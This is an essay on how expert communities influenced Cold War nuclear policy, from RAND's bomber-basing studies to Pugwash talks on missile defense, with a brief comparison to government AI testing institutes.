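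Other countries were slower, and not always because they misunderstood. Before India's 1974 nuclear explosion, American officials warned that using US-supplied material in a test would break the supply agreement. Indian officials replied that they read the agreement differently. Its wording was vague enough to allow both readings, and Nye said the two sides "talked past each other".

Nye's account of France is more encouraging. France had agreed to sell Pakistan a reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from spent reactor fuel, and French officials insisted that it was for civilian use. In July 1977 Nye showed one of them intelligence that Pakistan was trying to build a weapon, after it had been edited to conceal how the United States had obtained it. "If this is true, we'll have to change our position," the official said. Nye credited the change in the French view to the information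 rather than to American pressure. He was not a neutral witness, since he had delivered the information himself, and the United States had been objecting for some time. If he is right, one meeting changed the French view after months of argument had failed to do so. The official had to revise a belief about Pakistan but none of his own goals.

Nye also worried about which officials were learning. In many countries, atomic energy ministries close to the industry made nuclear policy, and they thought everything was fine. The Carter administration promoted a large international study of the nuclear fuel cycle partly to involve foreign ministries and presidents' offices. Nye counted the study a success because these offices began to pay attention, though the administration hadn't expected them to adopt the American view of plutonium.

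### The dates side by side

| Idea | First clear statement | One government adopts it | The rival accepts it | Agreement | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence as the main purpose of nuclear forces | 1946, Brodie | By 1967, United States | Disputed | 1972, implied by the ABM Treaty | 21 to McNamara's speech, 26 to the treaty |
| Survivable basing | 1946, Brodie's call to guarantee retaliation | By 1967, with 41 Polaris submarines | By the 1980s, with mobile missiles | None needed | 21 at most to American adoption |
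| Locks on weapons | 1958, as a problem | 1962, United States | Used other means by 1962 | None needed | 4 to Kennedy's order |
| Hotline | By 1962 | By 1963 | By 1963 | 1963 | 1 or more |
| Test ban | 1954, Nehru | March 1958, Soviet Union | August 1958, United States | 1963, partial | 4 to the first offer, 9 to the treaty |
| Non-proliferation | 1953, Atoms for Peace | By 1964, United States | By 1966 | 1968 | 11 to American adoption, 15 to the treaty |
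| Limits on ABM | By 1967 | By 1972 | By 1972 | 1972 | 5 or more |

An average of the last column would be meaningless because the rows stop at different events. The table suggests, though, that governments moved faster on measures that required neither side to give up weapons, such as the locks and the hotline. That fits McDonnell's finding that nuclear cooperation between great powers is more likely when neither thinks the other will gain by it, when officials are looking years ahead and when cheating is hard to hide. A change of belief can alter any of these conditions. In the test ban talks, for example, American officials learned things about seismology that convinced them cheating would be easy.

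### How far to trust the table

The start dates are chosen in hindsight. Brodie's essay appeared in 1946, and so did William Borden's *There Will Be No Time*, which predicted that nuclear forces would fight each other in a future war. Historians count from Brodie's essay because his view became the respectable one, but an official who read both works that year could not have known which to learn from. Both superpowers went on to aim missiles at each other's missiles, so governments arguably learned Borden's idea faster than Brodie's.

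The dates when governments adopted each idea are also uncertain. The American Prospect (1994) published a record of a National Security Council meeting on 20 July 1961 at which the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the director of the CIA, among others, presented plans for a surprise nuclear attack. If the magazine has read the document correctly, some of the most senior people in Washington still thought a first strike worth presenting to the president fifteen years after Brodie's essay, though planners study many things that nobody intends to do.

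Acceptance of an idea can also lapse, which the table does not show. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* argues that growing great-power competition is eroding the cooperation that supported the non-proliferation regime.

The worst problem is that nearly all the cases chosen are famous successes. On 21 July 1955 Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's aircraft photograph their territory. Moscow refused two weeks later. The Americans had much more to gain, as Eisenhower said, because the locations of their bases were already well known. McDonnell classes this "Open Skies" plan as an immediate failure. But a larger group of countries signed a treaty of that name in 1992, so the plan could equally go into the table with a lag of 37 years.

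India and Pakistan are missing too. When they tested weapons in 1998, they could draw on half a century of other countries' experience. China had done so early, rejecting the superpowers' example and settling for a small deterrent, though Arms Control Wonk reports that this restraint has been weakening. Indian and Pakistani strategists also expected small arsenals to be enough and dismissed Western warnings as patronizing. Pakistan's arsenal has since grown past a hundred weapons. Khan and Jacobs found that after ten years the two countries had no shared assessment of each other's nuclear capabilities, and that American intervention had defused almost all their crises. When India began work on missile defense, Pakistan responded with measures that included multiple warheads, decoys and more missiles, a reaction McNamara had explained in a speech published decades earlier.

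## How civilian strategists entered the US government

Albert Wohlstetter and his colleagues at RAND coined the terms "first-strike" and "second-strike" capability in the 1950s, and McNamara used them in San Francisco. Wohlstetter was a mathematical logician who had spent the late 1940s at a company that tried and failed to mass-produce prefabricated houses. Most of the other civilian strategists were economists, physicists or engineers, and few had any standing with the generals. By 1961 several of them held senior posts in Washington.

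### How experts gain influence

Haas (1992) defined an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognized expertise and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. Its members may come from different disciplines, but they share values that give them a reason to act and beliefs about what causes the problems in their field. They also agree on how to tell whether a claim is valid, and they pursue a common policy aim, presumably because they think it will make people better off.

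This definition of an epistemic community excludes many groups of experts, such as physicists who agree on the yield of a bomb but disagree about whether to build it. It also excludes a lobby whose members want the same law but have no common way of testing their claims.

Haas argued that such communities gain influence when officials need technical knowledge, not just guesses or raw data, to work out the consequences of a decision. The officials ask the experts what is at stake and sometimes learn from the answer what their own interests are. If the experts then take jobs in government agencies, their outlook can become routine there. But Haas also thought that the distribution of power among states strongly limits how far governments follow expert advice. He drew a similar caution from John Ikenberry's study of postwar economic planning, in which experts could agree only on matters removed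 from political conflict.

Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, applied the idea to nuclear arms control and described a process resembling evolution. Experts invent competing ideas, politicians select some of them, and the selected ideas survive in institutions and spread to other countries. By this account, the American government chose one group's theory as the basis for negotiating with the Soviet Union, and the theory ended up in the ABM Treaty. (How it reached Moscow is a separate story.)

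The group was less united than Haas's definition might suggest. Adler called it an aggregation of factions with common ground against their rivals. Some members thought clashing national interests caused wars and others blamed the weapons themselves, but both camps could support the same modest agreements.

In an evolutionary account, any idea a politician picks up looks influential, even if he would have done the same without it. To find out whether the experts made a difference, it helps to look at a case where a government had already decided to do something other than what they proposed.

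### The bomber bases

In May 1951 Charles Hitch, who ran RAND's economics division, asked Wohlstetter to study how the Strategic Air Command should base its bombers overseas. The Air Force had raised the question, and Wohlstetter at first thought it was a dull logistics problem.

SAC planned to keep most of its bombers on 30 bases in the United States in peacetime. When war began, nearly all the combat-ready medium bombers would move to about 70 overseas bases and fight from there. This made sense for aircraft like the B-47, which could attack targets about 1,750 nautical miles from its base, because even the closest bases in the United States were 3,300 miles or more from the Soviet industrial heartland.

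*Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues, 1954) compared this plan with the alternatives using four distances from the base: to the target, to a good point for entering Soviet defenses, to the source of supplies, and to the airfields from which the Soviets could attack the base. Moving a base closer to the target shortens its bombers' flight, but it also shortens the flight of Soviet bombers attacking the base.

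Overseas operating bases turned out to be too vulnerable. The analysts assumed that the Soviets would attack SAC's bases while SAC was carrying out its mission. Under the existing plan, they expected most of the force to be seriously damaged on the ground. Flying from the United States without refueling would have required much larger aircraft, which Soviet fighters could intercept more easily and whose cost rose increasingly steeply with range. Refueling in the air avoided the exposed bases, but the tankers cost so much that a given budget would have bought far less striking power.

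Wohlstetter and his colleagues preferred to keep the bombers in the United States and have them land overseas only to refuel. If a bomber spent two hours of a hypothetical 40-hour mission at a refueling base, a surprise raid on the base would catch, on average, one in twenty of the bombers that used it. A raid on a base where bombers were stationed would catch most of those that weren't flying. The system they recommended could destroy more targets than any other they examined, although the bombers still needed enough warning to evacuate their home bases.

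RAND presented the main results to the Air Force in a shorter report in March 1953. Many officers resisted them, and Congress had already provided $3.5 billion in a single year to build bases for the existing plan. Wohlstetter's team spent months briefing officers at Air Force headquarters and the commands, and an Air Staff committee reviewed the study. By the end of 1953 the Air Force had accepted the main conclusion. In the full report, dated April 1954, the analysts called SAC's plan the "formerly programmed system".

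The Air Force moved quickly, taking about two and a half years to get from a question to a change of plan. It accepted the new system within eight years of Brodie's essay on deterrence. The lag for survivable basing is up to 21 years if measured to the Polaris fleet of 1967, but one part of the government had acted on the idea much earlier.

The study was easy to accept. The Air Force had asked for it and could carry out its main recommendation without consulting Moscow or, for the most part, anyone else. The new system was expected to provide more striking power for the money and could use most of the overseas sites already planned. This was simple learning, because no one had to give up a goal.

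It is less clear how much of the change was due to RAND. Wohlstetter and colleagues wrote that the Air Force was modifying its plans because the Soviet nuclear stockpile was growing, and that the heavy bombers were already due to operate in much the way the researchers recommended. The Air Force might therefore have reached a similar system on its own, though probably later, because it had put so much money into the old one.

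### A force that stayed vulnerable

The new bases didn't make the bombers safe for long. In February 1954, Wohlstetter and Hoffman warned in *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960* that the defenses planned or recommended for the 1950s would be "entirely ineffective" against an intercontinental missile, which would arrive with essentially no warning.

Their next large study, RAND's *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950's and 1960's* (1956), concluded that a sensibly planned surprise attack could prevent the United States from retaliating on any large scale, even if Soviet forces were weaker than American intelligence estimated. SAC's bases were few and lightly protected, the radar network had large gaps, and crews took too long to evacuate their aircraft. The analysts proposed about 50 measures, including more radar to the south, faster evacuation, shelters against missile attack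 and spare airfields for bombers that survived. Together these would cost about 5 percent of planned spending on SAC and its defense.

They also explained why officials felt safer than they should have. In some of the government's war games, the Russians devastated the United States, but the United States always struck back because the designers had fixed the amount of warning in advance instead of letting the player on the Soviet side try to avoid the radar.

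The RAND analysts rejected the usual remedy of building more bombers, because one bomb could destroy many aircraft parked together. They also argued that a large but unprotected force would be more dangerous, because it would give the Soviets a reason to attack, since they could win only by striking first. They thought that both countries could protect their forces, and that this possibility was the most important source of stability. A practical question about American airfields had led them to something close to the case for arms control.

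The Air Force adopted many of the measures, but some took years. One was "fail-safe", under which bombers would take off on an ambiguous warning, fly to a set point and turn back unless they received an explicit order to continue.

### The delicate balance

These studies were secret. Wohlstetter (1958) presented the public version in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, a RAND paper that *Foreign Affairs* published in shorter form in January 1959. He argued against the common belief that two countries with hydrogen bombs would automatically deter each other, and named Churchill, George Kennan and Henry Kissinger among the many people who held it.

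The journalist Richard Rovere had written that even an enemy with ten thousand missiles would be foolish to attack a country that had ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers. Wohlstetter replied that Rovere had assumed the ten bombers would get through. He calculated that even if they stood in extremely strong shelters at ten separate places, the chance that one would survive such an attack was about one in a million.

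He listed six hurdles that a retaliatory force has to clear. It must operate safely and affordably in peacetime, survive the attack, receive the decision to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get past the defenses there, and destroy its targets despite shelters or evacuation. If seven in ten of the bombers that reach each of the five wartime hurdles clear it, only about one in six of the original force destroys its target, so the number of bombers before a war is a poor guide to the retaliation an aggressor would face.

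Wohlstetter was equally skeptical of new weapons. He cited a missile whose estimated cost rose from about $35,000 in 1949 to $2 million in 1957, and noted that such early claims were nearly always too optimistic.

Wohlstetter's treatment of Patrick Blackett, a British physicist and Nobel laureate, shows how hard it was for outsiders to take part in the argument. In 1956 Blackett wrote that the Americans were unlikely to have made a hydrogen bomb small enough for an intercontinental missile. He reasoned carefully from what he was allowed to know, but the Americans had secretly made one, and the mistake invalidated his calculations. Access to classified information helped Wohlstetter correct him, but it also made Wohlstetter's own claims hard for the public to check.

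Those claims were partly wrong, or at least premature. Wohlstetter expected that the United States might be unable to deter an attack at critical moments in the 1960s. But by late 1961, American intelligence had concluded that the Soviet Union had very few intercontinental missiles. He had described what Soviet planners could do with a force they might build but had not yet built.

### The arms control school

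The idea that rivals should cooperate to make each other's weapons less vulnerable predated the group that became known for it. Gallagher writes in *Re-thinking the Unthinkable* that a State Department panel under Robert Oppenheimer proposed in the early 1950s that the superpowers limit their weapons so that neither feared a "sudden knock-out blow". The panel also accepted that inspectors would have to work with less openness than Washington wanted. Neither government was ready for this, and American politics at the time was unfavorable to it.

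In late 1958, Western and Soviet-bloc experts met in Geneva to discuss ways of preventing surprise attack. The Westerners treated it as a technical problem. In a retrospective cited by Adler, Johan Holst observed that they often expected to convince the other side by logical argument. The Soviets wanted to discuss political measures in Europe, and the conference ended without agreement. Still, the conference made American scientists and officials work through a question they had mostly left to SAC. Earlier that year, the Eisenhower administration had created the Committee of Principals, in which the secretaries of state and defense and other senior officials coordinated arms control policy.

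Very little had been published on arms control. Jerome Wiesner, an MIT engineer who advised Eisenhower on science, complained of this in his foreword to *Arms Control*, a 1960 special issue of *Daedalus*, the journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. He blamed the small number of people who had worked on the subject rather than secrecy, since even the classified literature contained little about how to limit weapons. The journal's editor, Gerald Holton, thought that nobody could have assembled papers of this quality a year earlier.

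Most of the contributors met about 40 other specialists in May 1960 to argue over drafts. The guests included Wohlstetter, Fred Iklé, who had worked on the study of unauthorized detonation, and Paul Nitze, a former State Department official. The contributors disagreed more than the guest list suggests. Edward Teller wrote on whether arms control was feasible, while the psychoanalyst Erich Fromm argued for unilateral disarmament. The issue sold well for such a specialized work. The publishers quickly put out an enlarged edition early in 1961, sold 20,000 copies and printed it again.

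The Academy also held a summer study on arms control in 1960. Thomas Schelling, an economist, and Morton Halperin, a young political scientist, developed *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961) from it. In Gallagher's summary, they argued that both superpowers wanted to avoid all-out nuclear war, and that the risk of one depended less on the number of weapons than on how easily each side's forces could be destroyed and how reliably leaders could control them. They thought governments could reduce this risk by treaty, or without one by holding back as long as the rival did too.

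Schelling and Halperin also lowered the standard for verification. Earlier American negotiators had wanted proof that inspection would work before they accepted any limits. The new school required only that a government could detect a violation large enough to matter in time to respond. That made agreements possible with a country as secretive as the Soviet Union.

Most senior officers found the theory odd, according to the historian Marc Trachtenberg, whom Adler quotes. They understood it well, and saw that it seemed to require leaving Soviet missiles untargeted and American cities undefended.

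Hedley Bull, an Australian scholar whose book *The Control of the Arms Race* also appeared in 1961, was a more sympathetic critic. He agreed with much of the American approach but asked what political relations between the countries arms control would need in order to work. Gallagher argues that Bull's American colleagues pushed him to the margins because such questions were uncomfortable. They preferred problems they could analyze with a few simplifying assumptions and a lot of mathematics, partly because their claim to know better than the generals rested on this kind of analysis.

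### Into office

Wiesner wrote in 1960 that there was "little official willingness anywhere" to make arms control succeed. John Kennedy was elected president that November, and within a few months Wiesner was his science adviser. Nitze became an assistant secretary of defense, and his deputy was Henry Rowen, who had written the basing study with three others. McNamara made Hitch the Pentagon's comptroller, in charge of its budget.

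These men entered the government because a new president chose them and McNamara wanted people who could question the military's requests with figures, not because they had suddenly become more persuasive. This is the political selection that Adler describes, and it depended on Kennedy's narrow election victory.

Congress founded the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in September 1961. Senator Hubert Humphrey, who had written in Daedalus about how the government should organize itself for arms control, was a leading sponsor. The agency's first director, William Foster, had led the American experts at Geneva in 1958. The agency was founded a little over eight years after the Oppenheimer panel's report, and for most of that time the arms control school did not yet exist.

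An agency gives an idea a staff and a budget and lets it outlast the people who brought it in, but does not guarantee that anyone will listen. The United States had resumed nuclear testing earlier the same month.

### How much the strategists changed

The historian Bruce Kuklick argued that officials used the strategists' ideas mainly to justify decisions they had already made. The journalist Fred Kaplan, who wrote a history of the group, also doubted that its reasoning had determined weapons policy. The best evidence for their view is the number of missiles. Kennedy sped up the Minuteman and Polaris programs soon after taking office, and by 1967 the United States had more than 1,600 launchers of the two types. Yet RAND, and then Schelling and Halperin, had said that numbers were not the main problem.

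Officers could also adopt only the part of an argument they liked. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, an editorial response to Wohlstetter's essay, agreed with him that only forces that survived an attack could deter one, and concluded that American strength must be "overwhelming". A General Smith evidently read the essay as a case for retreating to a fortress America. Wohlstetter replied in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Another Look at the Importance of Overseas Bases* that he considered overseas bases "indispensable".

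The skeptics are right about the size of the arsenal, but the kinds of weapons the United States built fit the strategists' advice fairly well. Minuteman missiles sat in hardened silos, and Polaris missiles were hidden at sea. Schelling told Congress in 1969 that the vulnerability of retaliatory forces had become the main criterion for choosing weapons and designing agreements with Moscow. He had an interest in saying so, and the Navy would have wanted missile submarines anyway. The basing study is harder to explain as justification after the fact, because the Air Force had already decided on something else and then changed its mind.

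So the strategists probably had most influence over how the government protected its forces, where their advice gave the services something they wanted, and less over how many weapons it bought. Their influence on policy also did not last. Gallagher notes that the assumptions behind arms control changed more for political reasons than because anyone had disproved them. The officials who took over in 1981 also talked about strategic stability, but they thought it required American superiority. Nitze, who had been at the May 1960 meeting and later helped negotiate the ABM Treaty, campaigned in the late 1970s against SALT II, a further agreement to limit strategic weapons.

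### Experts on AI inside governments

Governments now employ technical AI experts directly. Britain set up what is now the AI Security Institute in 2023 and recruited senior researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation is smaller and belongs to the Commerce Department. Both test advanced models, in some cases before release, under voluntary arrangements with the companies. China's nearest counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of existing universities, laboratories and state research institutes. It has been more visible at international meetings than in testing models.

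This work has led some companies to fix their products. In 2025 the American center found security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take over the computer the agent was using, and OpenAI fixed them. Anthropic changed its safeguards after British and American testers found ways around them. These repairs took far less time than moving a bomber force, but laws or changes in government policy that followed from a test result are harder to name.

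RAND's client, the Air Force, owned the bombers and could order them moved. A government tester who finds a dangerous fault in an AI model has to persuade the company that owns the model and wants to sell it. The tester also relies on that company for access, so an expert in government may, like Blackett, reason well from incomplete information. Nuclear strategists could also agree that they needed to calculate how many weapons would survive an attack. AI researchers have no comparable figure, which makes it easier for officials to choose the expert they prefer.

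## How scientists carried the case against missile defense to Moscow

McNamara put the case against missile defense to Kosygin in June 1967, but Soviet scientists had heard it more than three years earlier. At a conference in Udaipur, India, in 1964, the American engineer Jack Ruina proposed that both countries ban ABM systems. His Soviet listeners opposed the idea, and one later said that they had not thought it even needed analysis. In December 1967 Ruina discussed ABM systems in Moscow with some of the same people, and at least one Soviet general sat at the back of the room.

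### The Pugwash conferences

The Udaipur meeting was one of the Pugwash conferences, which began in 1957 in the village of Pugwash, Nova Scotia, after Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein had urged scientists to meet and discuss the danger of nuclear war. The conferences are an early example of Track II dialogue, or talks between rival countries by people who do not formally represent their governments. Most participants were scientists who came as individuals, though the British politician Philip Noel-Baker also took part. Their reasons for coming varied. Kraft (2018) introduces case studies of Pugwash outside the two superpowers, in which a national group's involvement depended on factors such as the country's experience of the Second World War and its place in the arms race.

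Officials on both sides tolerated these contacts, probably because they took little effort, committed nobody and might produce useful information. *Notes from Washington Meeting* (1967) records a briefing that American officials gave the scientists before the December trip. Most of the officials thought the best result would be official talks with the Soviets. They also hoped to learn what several new Soviet weapons were for. Foy Kohler, a senior State Department official, advised the scientists to avoid any formal link with the US embassy, even if that meant finding their own interpreter. Someone at the National Security Council suspected that the Soviet invitation was a "fishing expedition", though both sides were looking for information.

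Soviet scientists needed clearance to attend such meetings, and some used the larger conferences to repeat the official line. At Sopot, in Poland, V. Y. Aboltin blamed the arms race partly on the military-industrial complex and its desire for profit, according to an abstract that Pugwash (1967) printed in its newsletter. A speech like that was safe to give and probably taught the Americans very little. Soviet scientists could report to their government more easily than they could get permission to travel. Mikhail Millionshchikov, who chaired the Soviet Pugwash Committee, was also vice president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, so whatever the committee's members told him reached a senior figure in a state institution.

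Pugwash (1964) claimed in its newsletter that there was "little doubt" its work had inspired a 1962 proposal by the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko. He had suggested that the superpowers keep a minimum deterrent as a stage on the way to disarmament. Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's former science adviser, mentioned in Moscow that he had once suggested such an "umbrella" himself, with 100 to 200 missiles on each side. His account makes Pugwash's claim more plausible, though Gromyko's advisers could have thought of the idea on their own.

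At the same meeting, the Soviet geochemist Aleksandr Vinogradov complained that governments had not carried out a single Pugwash proposal, and gave the non-proliferation treaty as an example. The treaty followed within a year. Pugwash (1976) later claimed to have contributed to the ABM Treaty as well, but admitted "only little progress" in reducing the danger of nuclear war.

### The argument and the Soviet objections

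Ruina wrote his Udaipur paper with the physicist Murray Gell-Mann. Americans at these meetings were already using the action-reaction argument that McNamara made in San Francisco in 1967. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *U.S.-Soviet Discussions*, the minutes that the American side kept in Moscow in 1967, explains the reasoning at greater length.

The defender has the harder job, because a few nuclear warheads can ruin a country and the defense has to stop nearly every one launched. Wiesner had reached this view years before, as staff director of the Gaither study, a government review of defense policy. Adler quotes him in *The emergence of cooperation* as saying the study convinced him that it was "not really feasible to protect the American people" in a global nuclear war.

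Decoys make the defender's job even harder. Wiesner told the Soviets that, as an engineer, he would much rather work on confusing the other side's defense than on building an effective one. American developers had already run into this difficulty with Nike-X, the system they were working on in the early 1960s. It had better radars and a faster short-range interceptor than its predecessor, but according to the National Academies' *Nuclear Arms Control*, it could not cope with the expected technology for penetrating defenses and the power of nuclear warheads.

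Ruina compared the arms race to a ratchet, which turns only forward. He also warned that the response to a missile shield could be more alarming than the shield itself. Americans thought of multiple warheads as essentially a way to get past a defense. But missiles carrying them could do more damage than single-warhead missiles, and the Soviets might take them for a first-strike weapon.

Missile defense matters most when arsenals are small. Suppose a country has 100 interceptors that never miss. They would stop 5 percent of an attack by 2,000 single-warhead missiles, but half of an attack by 200. Wiesner therefore thought that ABM would be "extremely unsettling" if both countries cut their arsenals to a minimum deterrent, as he hoped they would. If they gave up offensive missiles altogether, he thought a defense might be useful again, as insurance against a few missiles built in secret.

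The Soviet scientists had good replies to some of this. Millionshchikov explained that in 1964 they had assumed nobody could ban defensive systems without dealing with offensive ones. They could not have put a ban on defenses alone to the Soviet public, he said, "let alone to ourselves", because memories of the Second World War were too vivid. Their position was also sensible because the United States was then well ahead in long-range missiles. A ban on defenses alone would have preserved that lead and denied the Soviets whatever protection they hoped to build.

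Anatoly Blagonravov, an aerospace engineer, doubted that defenses drove improvements in missiles. He thought designers would keep making missiles more accurate, powerful and reliable whether or not anyone built interceptors, but he conceded that defenses could affect how many missiles a country wanted. Aleksandr Shchukin, a specialist in radio engineering, likewise disputed that missile defenses had led to multiple warheads. The American analyst George Rathjens replied that this was happening, and gave the Poseidon missile as an example. Both had a point, since the Pentagon also had other uses for Poseidon.

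Shchukin also attacked the idea of a "thin" ABM system, the kind McNamara had announced as a defense against China. He said a system thin enough not to affect the balance between the superpowers would be a cobweb that protected nobody. The physicist Lev Artsimovich added that the Soviets did not distinguish between thin and thick systems, and that perhaps the people who had introduced the distinction should have thought about it more. The Americans had no satisfactory answer. Ruina suggested calling the systems "limited" instead, but Millionshchikov pointed out that all systems were limited.

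### The study group

The Harvard chemist Paul Doty and Millionshchikov led a smaller group, the Soviet-American Disarmament Study, with members only from the two superpowers. It had not met properly for some time, and in Moscow Doty said he regretted that the two sides had not kept in close contact for three years.

The delay was mostly on the Soviet side. In late 1966 Millionshchikov thought he could invite a group to discuss missiles, but he failed to get clearance, which he blamed on the escalating war in Vietnam. A meeting planned for September 1967 fell through because approval came too late for the Americans to travel. A Soviet colleague said the approval had come "from the top", according to an intelligence report circulated with the National Security Council's *Soviets Invite US Scientists to Arms Control Meeting* (1967). On 7 December Doty (1967) sent Millionshchikov a list of questions.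 He asked whether the two sides could find mutually acceptable limits on missile defenses, and how these would interact with limits on offensive weapons.

When they finally met, the Americans began by accepting, in a memorandum by Wiesner, the Soviet preference for considering offensive and defensive weapons together. Vladimir Khvostov, a historian who had advised the Foreign Ministry, said this was very different from what he had heard at Udaipur. Wiesner replied that in 1964 the Americans had only been starting to assess the effects of ABM. Millionshchikov was very satisfied with what he called "a certain shift" in his colleagues' views.

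The Soviets also changed their position, though by less. They had refused even to analyze a ban in 1964, but their agenda now included ways of reducing ABM systems and keeping them thin. Wiesner had listed four possibilities, from letting the arms race run its course to limiting both kinds of weapon, and Khvostov wanted to concentrate on the last. Doty told the Soviets that the United States had about 2,200 delivery vehicles and asked whether there was a level at which they would also stop building. Millionshchikov answered with general remarks about confidence between nations, and nobody agreed to a number. The meeting produced a list of questions for further study but no proposals.

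Influence ran in both directions at this meeting, whereas in Adler's theory American ideas spread to the Soviet Union after the US government had chosen them. The Americans brought the argument that a missile shield makes the other side build more missiles, but the two governments later put missiles and interceptors on the same agenda, as the Soviets had wanted in 1964.

The lag before the ABM Treaty was five years counting from McNamara's meeting with Kosygin, but eight counting from Udaipur. The Soviet scientists took up to four of those eight years to begin studying an idea they had first dismissed.

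In 1968 the physicists Richard Garwin and Hans Bethe published an article in *Scientific American* explaining how an attacker could defeat a light ABM system with decoys, clouds of radar-reflecting chaff, and nuclear explosions that blind the system's radar. The article made the argument easier for outsiders to check, because a Soviet physicist could test much of the reasoning without learning any American secrets or trusting Garwin and Bethe.

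### Who could reach the leaders

The scientists needed to reach people who could influence ABM policy. The National Security Archive's *Participants in the December 1967 SADS conference in Moscow* lists the posts of those present. Shchukin, who argued at length that defense was moral, was a lieutenant general and deputy chief of the Military-Industrial Commission, which coordinated Soviet weapons programs. Anatoly Gryzlov, a colonel general on the General Staff who handled arms control, attended as an observer, as did people from the Foreign Ministry and the KGB. The Archive identifies another observer, listed in the minutes only as "Sokolov", as the first deputy defense minister, but the name is common, so this identification is slightly uncertain.

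The observers did not join the discussion, and some came and went. Still, they heard the case against missile defense, which threatened their own programs, from Americans who could answer their questions. The observers' presence may also explain why the Soviet scientists were careful about what they said.

The Soviet scientists knew they had less influence than the military. In 1967 several had told Americans that their biggest problem was opposition to arms talks in the Soviet military, which always seemed to have better access to Kosygin, according to an informal CIA comment in the National Security Council file. Millionshchikov said that if he recommended limits on ABM to a Soviet leader, he would be examined "as if he were a student", and he did not want to be unable to answer. A list of technical questions was therefore probably more useful to him than an appeal for peace.

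In 1967 Andrei Sakharov, who had helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, wrote to the Central Committee of the Communist Party that the moratorium on missile defense proposed by the United States would benefit both countries. He suggested a possible exception for limited defenses, according to the Sakharov Foundation's *Sakharov's Advice on ABM Defense*. He was not at the December meeting, so the American proposal had reached at least one important weapons scientist by some other route. The letter is good evidence of what Sakharov believed, but not of what the committee thought of his argument.

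Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces*, which draws on Soviet archives and interviews, makes the fullest case that scientists had influence across the Cold War divide. He argues that outsiders struggle to gain access to a centralized political system, but that if they persuade the leader, few people can stop him from acting on what they told him. The December meeting fits the first half of this argument, because Millionshchikov waited about a year for permission from the Soviet leadership.

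### Persuasion or circumstances

US officials also made the scientists' case to Moscow. On 16 January 1964 William Foster, director of the US arms control agency, had a long lunch with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, and argued that both countries could renounce major ABM systems. He thought such systems would cost at least $15 billion to $20 billion. *Negotiations of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty* (Nazarkin, 2021) quotes Dobrynin's account of the conversation. If Americans persuaded the Soviet leadership, some of the credit may belong to diplomats and to McNamara.

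Soviet leaders also had reasons to accept limits apart from anyone's arguments. The ABM system around Moscow was "hopelessly inadequate", according to the National Security Archive. Leaders who knew this may have decided that they were giving up very little. This explanation overlaps with the American scientists' influence, though, because their main claim was that such systems would not work, and a Soviet engineer disappointed by his own system would have been quicker to believe them.

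American officials found cost the easiest explanation to imagine. In *Notes from Washington Meeting*, Kohler put Soviet defense spending at 10 percent of national output or more. He thought the cost-conscious Kosygin might see the difficulty, but he was not at all sure that Brezhnev or the military did. The Soviet Union was rapidly building offensive missiles at the time, so if money was the constraint, it limited only some weapons.

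That buildup may have mattered more than its cost. By December 1967 American officials thought it reasonable to argue that the two countries had reached rough parity, if Soviet medium- and intermediate-range missiles were counted. Parity is the hardest of the rival explanations to dismiss, because it explains both why the Soviets refused in 1964, when they were behind, and why they agreed in 1972.

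The American decision in September 1967 to deploy an ABM system may have helped too. The Soviets could no longer assume that only they would have one, and they had some reason to expect the American version to be better. The minutes describe an impassioned speech by Artsimovich about how badly Soviet scientists needed computers. Wiesner replied that advanced computers were an essential part of an ABM system, which was one of the reasons Americans would not sell them.

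Different documents from inside the Soviet government would support each explanation:

| Explanation | What historians would expect to find in Soviet records |
|---|---|
| Scientists persuaded officials | Memoranda that cite the meetings and use the argument about offense reacting to defense, dated before officials changed their position |
| The Moscow system did not work | Test results that led officials to cut the system back, and no objection to building a better one later |
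| It cost too much | Planners pressing for cuts whatever the Americans did |
| The Soviets had caught up in missiles | Leaders rejecting limits while behind and accepting them soon after catching up, whoever was advising them |
| They feared losing an ABM race | Interest in a ban rising after September 1967, with reports on American radars and computers attached |

The American minutes can't replace these records, because they contain good evidence that some Soviet specialists had started to take the idea seriously but none that a Soviet leader had. Later Soviet behavior doesn't settle the question either. In 1991 the Soviet Union declared that the START I treaty on cutting offensive weapons would remain viable only if the parties complied with the ABM Treaty, according to *A History of the ABM Treaty in Russia* (2000). By then Soviet officials evidently understood the connection between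 missile defenses and offensive missiles. But they were objecting to American defenses, and the danger in those was easier for them to see than the danger in their own.

American leaders also had mixed motives. Top officials in the Nixon administration valued the treaty as a check on the Soviet strategic threat, according to the National Security Archive's *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972*. That would have been reason enough to sign even without Pugwash's influence.

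The scientists probably had a real but modest influence. Parity can explain why the Soviets became willing to make a deal, but not what the deal should contain, since a country with as many missiles as its rival might still want missile defenses. The American argument gave a reason to limit interceptors in particular. Soviet specialists had begun working through it by 1967, so some people in Moscow were already familiar with it when official talks began.

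### What made the channel work

Both delegations included people who understood the weapons, which kept the discussion concrete and let the Soviets find weak points that a diplomat might have missed. The physicist Pyotr Kapitsa asked why Americans praised Polaris submarines for being hard to destroy but worried about Soviet mobile missiles, which were also hard to destroy. Rathjens explained that submarines were large enough to count while they were under construction. Wiesner added that if a factory turned out mobile missiles like sausages, no one would know how many there were. To answer Kapitsa, the Americans had to say that they wanted to be able to count the weapons as well as to know they would survive.

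Privacy made mistakes less embarrassing to admit. When Kapitsa complained about American rocket bases around the Soviet Union, several Americans told him that their foreign bases had no missiles. He pointed instead to the aircraft there, which could carry nuclear weapons, and the discussion moved on. Millionshchikov, who had worried that China would use the meeting for propaganda, insisted that nobody say anything to the press and expected the Americans to describe the trip as purely scientific.

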